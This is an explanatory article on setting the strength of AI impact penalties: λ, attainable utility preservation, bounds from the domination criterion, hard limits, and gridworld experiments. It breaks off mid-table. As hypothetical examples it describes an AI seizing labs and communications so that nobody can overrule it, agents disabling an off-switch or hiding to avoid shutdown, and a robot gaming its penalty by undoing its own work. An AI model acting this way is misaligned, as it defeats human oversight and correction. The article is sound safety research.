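# Setting the strength of an AI's impact penalty for high-stakes tasks

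## What does an impact penalty do, and what does its coefficient control?

An impact penalty lowers an AI's score in proportion to how much the AI changes the world. The rest of the score rewards the AI for doing its task, such as moving boxes, filtering messages or curing patients. The designer multiplies the measured change by a penalty coefficient, λ (lambda), before subtracting it from the score, so a higher λ makes the AI more cautious. Researchers began working on impact penalties in the mid-2010s as a way to restrain AI systems without listing everything they should leave alone.

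*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the standard example of a robot rewarded for moving a box from one side of a room to the other, with a vase of water in its path. Since the reward covers only the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption in advance. These disruptions are side effects, meaning changes the AI causes that its task did not call for. If breaking something helps the task even slightly, and the score doesn't count the breakage, the robot scores higher by breaking it.

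This problem gets worse as systems become more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that shutting down the entire internet is compatible with the goal "filter spam", and that killing a patient is compatible with "cure this person's cancer", since it destroys all the cells in her body. They propose penalizing impact of any kind, rather than adding more safety clauses to the goal as the AI's power grows. Their score has the form U = u − μR, where u measures the task, R measures the impact and μ plays the same role as λ. They also want u to have an upper limit that the AI can get close to fairly easily, and R to have no limit. Otherwise the AI could accept any penalty, however big, in exchange for a bigger reward.

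Amodei and colleagues argue that change in general is a decent proxy for harm because the present state of the world tends to reflect human preferences, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same case by dividing an ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about how to behave in the environment whatever the task. Designers think hard about the task part and easily get the environment part wrong. A penalty on large changes roughly approximates the environment part, but it also penalizes improvements. If an AI found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing some other job, the penalty would discourage it.

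### Agents, rewards and baselines

Most of the work on impact penalties uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 if γ = 0.9 and to 250 if γ = 0.996.

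Measuring how much the agent has changed the world also requires a baseline, the course of events to compare against. The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had never acted, is a better choice than the starting state. Comparing with the starting state penalizes the agent even for the movement of a clock's hands, so it may try to stop the clock. To define the inaction baseline, researchers give the agent a "no-op", an action that does nothing. Armstrong and Levinstein instead compare with a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on.

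Measuring impact against an inaction baseline can give an agent a reason to undo its own work. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. Because the vase breaks in the baseline, the world differs from the baseline for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. The robot can therefore collect its reward and then reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. The paper's remedy is a stepwise inaction baseline, which at every step compares acting now with doing nothing now. The robot is then penalized only once for the rescue and has no reason to undo it.

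Doing nothing can be harmful. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving on a highway, which would probably crash if it did nothing.

### The attainable utility formula

The most widely used measure of "change" is attainable utility preservation (AUP), developed by Turner and colleagues. Alongside the task, the designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which are extra reward functions, often random ones. The agent never pursues these goals, but it tracks how well it could do on each of them and is penalized when an action changes that. A big change to the world usually helps or hinders many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and one of those may be the goal the designers should have specified in the first place.

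A Q-value expresses such a prospect. Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect on a given goal if it takes action a in state s and from then on acts as well as possible for that goal. With ∅ for the no-op and Q₁ to Qₙ for the auxiliary goals, the full formula is:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, ∅)|

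SCALE(s) = Q₁(s, ∅) + … + Qₙ(s, ∅)

R(s, a) is the ordinary task reward. PENALTY adds up, over the auxiliary goals, how far the action moves each prospect from where doing nothing would leave it. SCALE is the sum of the prospects under doing nothing, so the fraction gives the change as a share of what the agent could already achieve. (This version of SCALE needs auxiliary rewards that are positive. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to use the penalty of some mild action as the yardstick.)

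An example with two auxiliary goals shows how the penalty works. A robot stands on a grid with a vase in the next square to the east and a charging dock one square beyond that. One auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 at the end of every step on which the vase is whole, and the other does the same for every step on which the robot is at the dock. Let γ be 0.9. If the robot does nothing on this step, the vase goal is worth 10 and the dock goal is worth 8.1, because the robot can then reach the dock only on the third step. Compared with doing nothing, walking east smashes the vase but gets the robot to the dock a step sooner. Stepping north to begin a detour spares the vase but delays the robot's arrival by a step.

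| Action | Vase goal | Dock goal | PENALTY | PENALTY / SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Walk east through the vase | 0 | 9 | 10 + 0.9 = 10.9 | 10.9 / 18.1 ≈ 0.60 |
| Step north around it | 10 | 7.29 | 0 + 0.81 = 0.81 | 0.81 / 18.1 ≈ 0.04 |

Suppose the task reward is 1 for walking east and 0.7 for the slower detour, and ignore later steps. With λ at 0.2, walking east scores about 0.88 and the detour 0.69, so the robot walks east and breaks the vase. With λ at 1, the scores are about 0.40 and 0.66, so it takes the detour.

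The 0.9 in the second row is a penalty for an improvement, since smashing through the vase makes the dock easier to reach. Turner and colleagues use the absolute value in the formula to penalize gains in power as well as losses. If an agent expects its operators to switch it off, hiding improves its prospects on nearly every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

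### What λ expresses, and in what units

Turner and colleagues interpret λ, "loosely speaking", as the designer's belief about how misspecified the task reward might be. A designer who was certain the reward captured everything of value could set λ to zero, while one who suspects it leaves a lot out should set λ higher, so that the agent is penalized more for disturbing things.

Lindner and colleagues also interpret λ through constrained optimisation. A designer could forbid the agent to exceed a fixed amount of impact and let it maximise reward within that limit. In the penalised version, λ is the penalty per unit of impact that leads the agent to choose the same behaviour. On this reading, choosing λ is an indirect way of choosing a limit.

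If the coefficient λ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent causes the harm the penalty was meant to prevent, as Naiff and Goel (2023) observe in their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*. Penalties on present-day systems show a milder form of this trade-off. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports that, among language-model agents that could do favours for one another, a penalty on favours that hurt an absent team cut the harm rate from 43.9% to 24.1%, but also cut the rate of favours from 77.5% to 70.5%.

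The right value for λ depends on the units of reward. Dividing by SCALE removes the effect of the auxiliary rewards' units. If someone multiplies every auxiliary reward by ten, PENALTY and SCALE both grow tenfold and the fraction doesn't change. An action that destroyed all the agent's prospects on all the auxiliary goals would have a fraction of exactly 1, so its penalty would be λ. But λ is an amount of *task reward*, and the designer chose the size of the task reward freely.

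Proposition 1b of *Conservative Agency* makes this exact. Replace the task reward R with cR + b, where c is a positive number and b is any constant. An ordinary reinforcement learner would behave as before, because every policy keeps its rank. An AUP agent may not, unless the designer also multiplies λ by c. The proof takes one line:

cR + b − cλ × PENALTY / SCALE = c × R_AUP + b

The new score is the old one scaled and shifted, so the best policy is the same. In the vase example, setting c = 10 and b = 0 makes the task rewards 10 and 7. If λ stays at 1, walking east scores about 9.4 and the detour scores 7.0, so the robot now breaks the vase. Raising λ to 10 makes it take the detour again.

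So a reader can't tell how cautious an agent is from "λ = 1" without knowing what a success is worth. This also somewhat weakens the interpretation of λ as a belief, because the correct λ changed when the rewards went from 1 to 10, even though the designer's doubts about the reward did not. A belief can guide the choice of λ once the units are fixed, but it can't determine λ alone. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) lists the lack of a principled way to pick λ for a desired level of safety among the main limitations of the original AUP.

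The penalty also depends on how far ahead the comparison looks. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent disables the switch now, the goal's value is 250 (at γ = 0.996). If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, and the value is 249. The change, before scaling, is therefore only 1. If disabling the switch is instead compared with continued inaction, which leads to shutdown, the change is 250. The usual fix is to simulate several steps of inaction before taking the difference. Without it, a λ that looks strict may barely penalize the first step of a very large plan.

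Changing λ also cannot correct a flawed impact measure. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a little waste, mostly toxic, and another produces more waste, all harmless. The penalty favours the toxic reaction. Raising λ eventually shuts the plant down, while lowering it leaves the risk of toxic waste.

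### When the task itself is a large change

The examples so far pair a small wanted effect with a large unwanted one. Naiff and Goel organise their review around a similar puzzle from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky: how to make an AI put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. The task is far beyond present technology, but its intended effect is small. An impact penalty is meant to keep the AI from causing other effects.

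Suppose instead that a health ministry asks an AI to stop a dangerous outbreak. The AI has three options:

- It can do nothing, and the disease spreads.
- It can contain the outbreak by targeted measures, such as tracing contacts, sending tests and vaccines to the affected districts and closing a few sites for some weeks.
- It can take control of laboratories and communications everywhere. This ends the outbreak slightly faster and with more certainty, and leaves nobody in a position to overrule the AI.

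Containment is the adequate plan here because it does the job well enough and causes no unacceptable harm. The takeover, the overreaching plan, scores higher on the stated task but causes harm that no one would agree to. If the reward counts only infections, an AI with λ set to zero picks the takeover.

The penalty is supposed to rule that out, but containment is a big change too. Thousands of people are alive who would have died, and hospitals, travel and trade all run differently. A measure that compares the world with the inaction baseline penalizes all of this, because the epidemic happens in the baseline. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as a basic difficulty for penalties that use inaction as their reference. When the default outcome is bad, the agent may avoid the task altogether, or finish it and then restore the default, which for the outbreak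 would mean letting the disease back in. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same problem with an asteroid on course for Earth. A single low-impact AI will not aim the laser that would deflect the asteroid, so they propose splitting the aiming between two AIs, each of which acts as if the other were switched off.

AUP instead measures changes in the agent's own ability to achieve its auxiliary goals, so it should penalize a takeover, which would let the AI achieve almost anything, far more than a vaccination campaign. But it also penalizes the campaign, because the AI needs data, supplies and some authority over people's movements, all of which change what it could achieve. With the stepwise baseline, it can penalize a temporary measure twice, once for closing an airport and again for reopening it, because each action departs from leaving things as they are. The λ that makes the takeover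 unattractive also multiplies these penalties, and if it is high enough, the highest-scoring option is to let the outbreak continue.

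## How is the usable range of coefficients worked out?

The health ministry needs a λ low enough for containment to be worth its impact, yet high enough to make the takeover unattractive. Alexander Turner, lead author on *Conservative Agency*, worked out most of the mathematics for finding such a value in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020). He published it under the name TurnTrout on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers. The post assumes that someone has already found a good impact measure, one that grades every catastrophic plan as high-impact, but the designer still has to decide how much impact to allow.

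The agent in the post chooses among whole plans instead of single actions. Each plan has a utility u, which is how well it does on the stated task, and an impact i. The agent picks the plan with the highest value of

u − λ × i

The post divides the impact by a number R, which is the same as multiplying it by λ = 1/R. For a reinforcement learner, a plan is a policy. The policy's utility is its total discounted reward from the starting state, and its impact is the total discounted penalty before it is multiplied by λ.

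### Mowing lawns and delivering newspapers

TurnTrout explains the choice with an example about odd jobs. Someone with four free hours can mow a lawn ($20, 1 hour), do a newspaper round ($45, 4 hours) or tend a garden ($15, 1 hour). Dollars stand in for utility and hours for impact, so λ is the dollar value they place on an hour of their time. The table gives the value of each job at three settings of λ.

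| Job | λ = 25 | λ = 11.25 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mow the lawn | −5 | 8.75 | 15 |
| Newspaper round | −55 | 0 | 25 |
| Tend the garden | −10 | 3.75 | 10 |

If an hour is worth more than 20 dollars to her, she does nothing. Between 8.33 and 20 dollars she mows the lawn, and below 8.33 she delivers newspapers. She never gardens, because mowing takes the same hour and pays more. A plan is "dominated" when another plan has a higher utility and no more impact, and this kind of agent never picks one.

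The newspaper round beats mowing only for someone who values her time at less than 8.33 dollars an hour. The round pays 25 dollars more than mowing and takes 3 hours longer, and 25/3 is 8.33. Its average rate is higher, at 45 dollars for 4 hours, or 11.25 dollars an hour, but that is the threshold for choosing the round over doing nothing. If she values her time at 10 dollars an hour, for example, the round leaves her 5 dollars better off than doing nothing, but mowing leaves her 10 dollars better off, so she should mow.

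The same comparison works for any two plans. Suppose plan B has a higher utility than plan A and also a higher impact. The agent prefers B when u_B − λ × i_B is greater than u_A − λ × i_A, which rearranges to

λ < (u_B − u_A) / (i_B − i_A)

TurnTrout calls this the domination criterion. The right-hand side is the extra utility B gives per extra unit of impact, and the agent switches from A to B when λ drops below this value.

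A second theorem in the post is that deals get worse over time. As λ falls, each new plan the agent adopts brings less extra utility per unit of extra impact than the one before. The "low-hanging fruit" in the post's title refers to this pattern. Compared with doing nothing, the newspaper round earns 11.25 dollars an hour, which is the average of one hour at mowing's rate of 20 dollars and three more at 8.33. Mowing accounts for the best-paid hour, so the remaining three must pay less than the average.

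So the agent picks a given plan, if it ever picks it, over a single interval of λ. To find these intervals, a designer would discard the dominated plans, start from the plan with the least impact (usually doing nothing), work out which remaining plan overtakes it first as λ falls, and repeat from there. A real AI has far too many plans for this, but a short list is enough to see what the usable range depends on.

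### The range for three plans

The outbreak example has three plans. Doing nothing has a utility and an impact of 0. Containment, the adequate plan, has utility u_a and impact i_a. The takeover, the overreaching plan, has a higher utility u_c and a higher impact i_c. The post doesn't cover this case, and the bounds here are derived by applying its domination criterion.

Containment has to beat doing nothing, so λ must be below

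U = u_a / i_a

Containment also has to beat the takeover, so λ must be above

L = (u_c − u_a) / (i_c − i_a)

The usable range is everything between L and U. Above U the AI lets the outbreak continue, and below L it takes over.

Suppose containment has a utility of 1 and an impact of 10, while the takeover has a utility of 1.5 and an impact of 100. Then U is 1/10, or 0.1, and L is 0.5/90, or about 0.0056.

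| λ | Do nothing | Contain | Take over | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −18.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | −3.5 | Contain |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Contain |
| 0.002 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.3 | Take over |

At a λ of 0.01, the takeover scores better than doing nothing, but the AI still contains the outbreak. Compared with containment, the takeover adds 0.5 of utility and 90 units of impact, which bring a penalty of 0.9. A designer who only checked that the takeover scored worse than inaction would therefore require a λ above 0.015, which is stricter than necessary when containment is available.

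The upper bound in this example is 18 times the lower one. This ratio is a better measure of the margin for error than the difference between the bounds, because changing the units of utility multiplies both bounds by the same factor. With a ratio of 18, a designer who aims for a λ of about 0.024 can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction and still get containment.

Dividing U by L and rearranging gives

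U / L = (u_a / (u_c − u_a)) × (i_c / i_a − 1)

The first factor is the value of doing the job adequately divided by the extra value the AI's own scoring gives to overreaching, which here is 1/0.5, or 2. The second is the ratio of the takeover's impact to containment's, minus 1, which here is 10 − 1, or 9. Higher stakes can change both factors.

A usable λ exists only if this ratio is greater than 1. Setting L below U gives (u_c − u_a) × i_a < u_a × (i_c − i_a). Adding u_a × i_a to both sides leaves u_c × i_a < u_a × i_c, which is the same as

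u_a / i_a > u_c / i_c

So the adequate plan must yield more utility per unit of impact than the overreaching plan. In the example, the adequate plan yields 0.1 and the overreaching plan yields 0.015. Naiff and Goel worry that the "safe and effective" middle between an idle AI and a harmful one may be hard to find, or unstable. If this condition fails, that middle doesn't exist, and no λ works even if the designer knows every number exactly.

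To calculate L, the designer has to know both the impact of the takeover and how highly the AI would score it. In the comments on TurnTrout's post, Donald Hobson gave the extreme example of a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000. No ordinary λ would stop an AI from carrying it out, and Hobson concluded that a hard limit on impact is better than a coefficient. Turner replied that utility in his framework runs only from 0 to 1.

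A ceiling on utility deals with Hobson's case, and it helps most when the adequate plan scores close to the ceiling. If containment scores 0.9 out of a possible 1, overreaching can add at most 0.1, so the first factor in the ratio is at least 9. If containment scores only 0.5, the factor could be as low as 1. This is a second reason for Armstrong and Levinstein's requirement that the AI should be able to get near the maximum task score without much difficulty.

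### More than three plans

A capable AI will have many more than three options, and most of the extra options narrow the range. Each overreaching plan sets a lower bound on λ, and each plan that does less than the adequate one sets an upper bound. The value of λ has to fall between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

Suppose the AI could also close the schools in the worst-hit town and do nothing else, which has a utility of 0.6 and an impact of 3. Containment then has to score higher than closing the schools as well as higher than inaction. Compared with closing the schools, containment adds 0.4 of utility and 7 units of impact, so the upper bound drops from 0.1 to about 0.057. With a coefficient somewhat above that, the AI would only close the schools.

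Now suppose the AI could also seize just the phone network, for a utility of 1.4 and an impact of 40. This plan has 0.4 more utility than containment and 30 more units of impact, which raises the lower bound from 0.0056 to about 0.013. With both plans included, the ratio between the bounds falls from 18 to about 4.3.

As λ fell, the AI would seize the phone network before attempting a full takeover. The takeover therefore no longer affects the lower bound, even though it is the worst thing the AI could do. The bound depends on the overreaching plan that offers the most extra utility for its extra impact, and that plan may look fairly modest, so a designer who imagines only the most dramatic catastrophe will tend to set λ too low.

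Additional plans can also help if they are adequate. For example, a plan that contained the outbreak with half the impact would raise the upper bound.

### Good plans that no coefficient selects

Under a hard impact limit, the AI picks the highest-utility plan the limit allows. In the original three-plan example, any limit from 10 to just under 100 produces containment.

For every undominated plan, there is an impact limit under which the AI would pick it. The designer can set the limit to that plan's own impact, since no plan with the same impact or less has a higher utility. TurnTrout proves that every plan the AI picks under some λ is also one it would pick under some limit, but that some undominated plans are not optimal under any λ.

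For example, the disease might have spread further, so that the AI has to close borders and redirect much of the country's medical supply to contain it. Containment would then have an impact of, say, 70, while the utilities stay at 1 and 1.5 and the takeover's impact stays at 100. Containment still works and still has less impact than the takeover.

| λ | Do nothing | Contain | Take over | The AI's choice |
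|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 0.016 | 0 | −0.12 | −0.1 | Do nothing |
| 0.015 | 0 | −0.05 | 0 | Tie between nothing and takeover |
| 0.014 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Take over |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Take over |

As λ falls, the AI goes straight from doing nothing to taking over. Containment would need a λ below 0.0143 to beat inaction and above 0.0167 to beat the takeover, so no value of λ would make the AI choose it. With a hard limit of 80 instead, the AI would choose containment.

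The plans can be pictured as pins on a board, with impact on the horizontal axis and utility on the vertical, and a string stretched tightly over the top of them from doing nothing to the plan with the highest utility. A penalty can select only the plans whose pins touch the string. In the example, the string runs straight from (0, 0) to (100, 1.5), so its height is 1.05 at an impact of 70. Containment has that impact but a utility of only 1, so it lies just below the string and a penalty can't select it.

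Mathematicians who work on problems with several competing objectives have known this for a long time. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue partly for this reason that machine-learning researchers should stop using fixed penalties for requirements that are not negotiable. In one of their examples, restated in terms of utility and impact, the agent can pick any angle x between 0 and 90 degrees, for a utility of 1 − cos(x) and an impact of sin(x). If impact is limited to 0.5, the agent picks 30 degrees. No coefficient λ makes it pick that angle, because each extra unit of impact adds more utility than the one before. The agent picks 0 degrees when λ is above 1 and 90 degrees when λ is below 1.

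The opposite pattern, in which each extra unit of impact yields less than the one before, is the favourable case. Ramirez and colleagues show that when a problem is convex, a condition that includes steadily diminishing returns, the optimal solution under an impact limit is also optimal under the penalty, given the right coefficient. Setting λ therefore works as an indirect way of choosing an impact limit when returns diminish, but may not when they don't.

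High-stakes tasks could easily break this pattern. Half a vaccination campaign may do little to stop an epidemic if transmission continues, and deflecting an asteroid half as far as needed achieves nothing. Such tasks require a lot of impact before they yield most of their utility. A usable range can still exist, because the adequate plan may yield more utility per unit of impact than any overreaching one. But if control over more people and supplies keeps making the response more effective, a takeover may yield the most utility per unit of impact.

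### An experiment with a submarine

Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, found this gap in a small video game called Deep Sea Treasure. The agent steers a submarine towards one of ten treasures and loses a point for each step. The more distant treasures are worth more. The game has the same form as a task with an impact penalty, with treasure as the utility and time as the impact, although it is unrelated to AI safety. Shah and Jeewa's score was a weighted sum of treasure and negative time, with weights that added up to 1. Dividing the score by the weight on treasure gives treasure minus λ times time.

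The agent was trained under 11 different weightings, for 400,000 steps each, and the experiment was repeated ten times. All ten treasures correspond to undominated solutions, but the agent trained on a weighted score found only two of them, the nearest treasure and the farthest. In the same game, a learning method that tracks many trade-offs at once, instead of a single weighted score, found nine of the ten.

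Even so, training might have failed, or testing more closely spaced weights might have found more treasures. Shah and Jeewa mention that some weightings may never have settled on an optimal solution. But the domination criterion shows that no weight could have made at least one of the missing treasures the best choice. After discounting, the nearest treasure is worth 1 at a time cost of 1, and the farthest is worth 18.61 at a cost of 8.64. The missing treasure is worth 13.71 at a cost of 8.33. It beats the nearest treasure only if λ is below about 1.7 and the farthest only if λ is above about 15.8, so no λ lets it beat both.

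*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) confirms that only two policies in the original game are ever optimal, whatever the weighting. Its experiments therefore use a redesigned map on which each treasure is the best choice for about 10% of the weightings. The number of options a coefficient can select depends on which options the agent has, and outside a game the designer usually can't change those.

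### When every action has a large impact

Sometimes the impact measure leaves no workable λ, even for an easy task. Lindner and colleagues describe environments that are highly sensitive to whatever the agent does, such as one where moving around alters the weather weeks later. If the measure counts those changes, every plan except doing nothing receives a large extra penalty. The agent then stays idle unless λ is small, and when λ is small it may cause harm, because the measure doesn't separate dangerous effects from chaotic ones.

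We can quantify this with the three-plan bounds. In the earlier example, containment has an impact of 10 and the takeover has an impact of 100. If we add 200 units of impact from weather to both, the lower bound stays at 0.0056 because the difference between the two plans hasn't changed. The upper bound falls from 0.1 to 1/210, or about 0.0048, because containment now looks far more disruptive than inaction. The upper bound is now below the lower bound, so there is no usable range, even though neither plan has changed what it does. With these numbers, the range disappears once the extra impact reaches 170.

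The problem comes from the inaction baseline. If the same 200 units were also added to doing nothing, the original range would be restored, because only differences between plans affect the choice.

Lindner and colleagues expect the problem to grow as the AI gets better at predicting detailed consequences, since an AI that can't foresee its effect on the weather won't count it. They advise against making the AI worse at prediction, because it needs that ability to avoid side effects. A hard limit works better here. The AI still chooses containment under any limit from 210 up to just under 300, but the designer has to know about the 200 units to set such a limit.

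### Whether a hard limit is better

So far the comparison favours the limit, which can select every plan that a penalty can and some that a penalty can't. Choosing a limit also takes less information. The designer only has to know roughly how much impact the adequate and overreaching plans have, whereas to choose λ she also has to know their utilities, including how highly the AI would score a plan that nobody wants it to carry out. A limit also doesn't have to change if every utility is multiplied by ten.

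TurnTrout works mainly with the penalty rather than a hard limit, partly because the penalty captures diminishing returns. An AI under a hard limit has no reason to reduce its impact any further once it is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 80 and the AI can contain the outbreak in two ways, one with a utility of 1 and an impact of 10, the other with a utility of 1.001 and an impact of 75. Under the limit, it picks the second and causes 65 extra units of disruption to gain 0.001 in utility. Under a penalty, it picks the first at any λ above about 0.000015. If the impact measure is imperfect, some of those 65 units could be serious harm.

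Another of TurnTrout's reasons is that a penalty tends to give the designer more room to relax it before the AI causes a catastrophe. This is correct with the original numbers, since the penalty's usable range spans a factor of 18, while the limit's runs from 10 to 100, a factor of 10. But the advantage depends on the takeover's utility. If that were 3 instead of 1.5, the penalty's range would span a factor of only 4.5, while the limit's would stay the same. When the takeover has ten times the impact of containment, the penalty gives the designer more room only if the takeover has less than 1.9 times the utility of containment. Half-measures such as closing the schools narrow the penalty's range further but don't affect the limit's.

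Ramirez and colleagues also think the choice between a limit and a penalty affects accountability. Anyone can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and raising the limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. They concede that a penalty is often more natural for discouraging something that has no clear threshold. Impact seems to fit this description, since no health ministry has a figure for how much its outbreak response may change the world. But a designer setting λ still needs some idea of where overreach begins, because she can't calculate L without it.

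A suitable coefficient can also be hard to find even when one probably exists. In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%, and tried 20 coefficients over six orders of magnitude. None came within a percentage point of the target. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next one up, about 2.15, gave 75% or more. They accept that a finer search might find a value in between. The target was stricter than avoiding two bad plans, so the result doesn't translate directly into a usable range for an impact penalty. But it means that a search in steps of about a factor of two can miss the right value.

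Before searching for a coefficient, the designer would like to know whether any coefficient can produce the desired solution. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking this requires knowing the trade-off between the two quantities around the limit, which means first solving the problem with the hard limit.

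## How sensitive were gridworld agents to the coefficient?

To calculate the bounds on λ, a designer needs the utility and impact of every plan that matters, and she rarely has those numbers. In a small enough environment, she can instead train agents at many values of λ and watch what they do. Turner and colleagues did this for AUP in *Conservative Agency* (2019, revised 2020), using gridworlds, which are simple simulations in which an agent moves one square at a time.

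### Five environments and a hidden score

Each of the five gridworlds pairs an easy task with one side effect.

| Environment | Task | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal square | Pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays stuck |
| Damage | Reach a goal square | Bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth |
| Correction | Reach a goal square | Disabling an off-switch that would shut the agent down after two steps |
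| Offset | Push a vase off a conveyor belt before the belt destroys it | Putting the vase back on the belt |
| Interference | Reach a goal square | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person |

The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. An episode, meaning one attempt at the task, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps, whichever comes first.

The agent earns a reward of 1 for completing the task. Turner and colleagues subtract 2 from its performance score if it causes the side effect. The agent never observes this deduction, which represents whatever a designer forgot to include in the reward. An agent that completes the task scores 1 without the side effect and −1 with it, and an agent that does nothing scores 0. In Correction, the best possible score is 0 because the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch.

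For each trial, the researchers drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each of which gives every state of the gridworld a reward between 0 and 1. The agent trained for 6,000 episodes and explored at random for the first 4,000. The published learning curves average 50 trials. The default discount factor was 0.996 and the default λ was 0.67. This λ comes from the first version of the paper, which instead used a setting called N, equal to 100/λ, with a default of 150.

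The researchers varied the penalty coefficient λ for a model-free agent, which learns from experience without a simulator for looking ahead. The agent calculates its penalty by comparing an action with doing nothing for one step.

### The ceiling at λ = 1

When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any environment, whatever its auxiliary goals. Turner (2022) explains in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that reprints the study, that reaching the goal ends the episode. The agent can then earn no more reward on any auxiliary goal, so all its auxiliary values drop to zero. PENALTY / SCALE is exactly 1 for this and any other action that reduces all auxiliary values to zero.

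The step that reaches the goal therefore scores 1 − λ, which is 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67 and −0.5 at a λ of 1.5. At 1.5, the agent does better by staying where it is, because doing nothing has no penalty.

The steps on the way to the goal add small penalties, so the real ceiling on λ is below 1, by an amount that depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the route takes eight steps, and each of the first seven changes the agent's auxiliary prospects by a share of 1 − γ, which is roughly the effect of delaying a distant goal by one step. After discounting, the agent reaches the goal only if λ is below γ⁷. This ceiling is 0.97 when γ is 0.996 but 0.48 when γ is 0.9, so with the lower discount factor the agent would stay put at the default λ.

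This estimate fits what Turner and colleagues observed. Agents with a low γ incurred large penalties just for moving, because their auxiliary values depended heavily on their immediate surroundings. Performance in Options was best at a γ of about 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, where the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary values. A designer who copies λ from one agent to another therefore has to copy the discount factor too, or work out λ again.

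The adequate plan in these gridworlds has a utility and an impact of about 1 each, which puts the upper bound from the three-plan analysis near 1. Nearly all of that impact comes from the episode ending. Walking to a square and harmlessly stopping there gets the same penalty as an action that destroys everything the agent could have used. If the episode continued after the agent reached the goal, only the steps would count. Their total impact might be 0.03, which would put the upper bound above 30. The upper bound of 1 is therefore little evidence of how strong a penalty an agent could tolerate in a task that doesn't end this way.

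*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes a gridworld experiment that penalized the agent for breaking a stated constraint, not for its impact. Coefficients of 1, 5 and 10 all looked like good choices, while 0.001 gave results close to those with no penalty. A plan that respects the constraint incurs no penalty, so multiplying the coefficient by ten need not stop the agent from doing its task. The coefficient of an impact penalty can be set too high, because even an adequate plan changes something and is penalized for it.

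### Why a small λ let the side effect return

In Options, the agent went back to pushing the crate into the corner when λ was small. Turner and colleagues describe the threshold only as "small values", but by the domination criterion it depends on how much the agent gains from the side effect. Here the agent gains only time, because it earns a reward of 1 whether it pushes the crate down into the corner or takes the longer way round.

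If the detour takes two extra steps, the short route is worth about 0.008 more at a discount factor of 0.996. Suppose the short route also has 0.05 more impact, because a stuck crate hinders many auxiliary goals. Then the agent takes the detour only if λ is above 0.008/0.05, or 0.16. With a ceiling of 0.97, the usable range would span a factor of about six. The default of 0.67 would be inside that range but fairly close to the top, and raising it by half would produce an agent that never reached the goal.

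The 0.05 is a guess, but the environment itself makes the gain from the side effect tiny. A light penalty is enough to stop an agent from doing something that barely helps it.

Offset and Interference can't show how low λ can be set, because an agent with no penalty behaves well in both. They test whether the penalty creates a new problem, such as an incentive to put the rescued vase back. Options and Damage are the only environments where an ordinary agent causes harm and the model-free AUP agent, at a suitable λ, finishes the task without causing any.

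Imperfect learning can also look like a badly chosen coefficient. *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, the post in which Turner announced the first version of the study, reports that the agent succeeded in only 14 of 20 runs with the crate and that it interfered when it shouldn't have in an early form of the Interference environment at N = 90 (λ of about 1.1). Planning agents that used the same learned auxiliary values behaved well at that setting, so Turner suspected the learning process. He later confirmed this and updated the paper. A designer who sees an agent misbehave at some λ may therefore need to train it longer before changing the coefficient. The number of auxiliary goals mattered less than one might expect, since five random ones were enough.

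### The off-switch

The table shows how three agents did at suitable settings. "One-step AUP" is the model-free agent, and "nine-step AUP" is a planning agent with a perfect simulator of the gridworld.

| Environment | No penalty | One-step AUP | Nine-step AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Fails | Passes | Passes |
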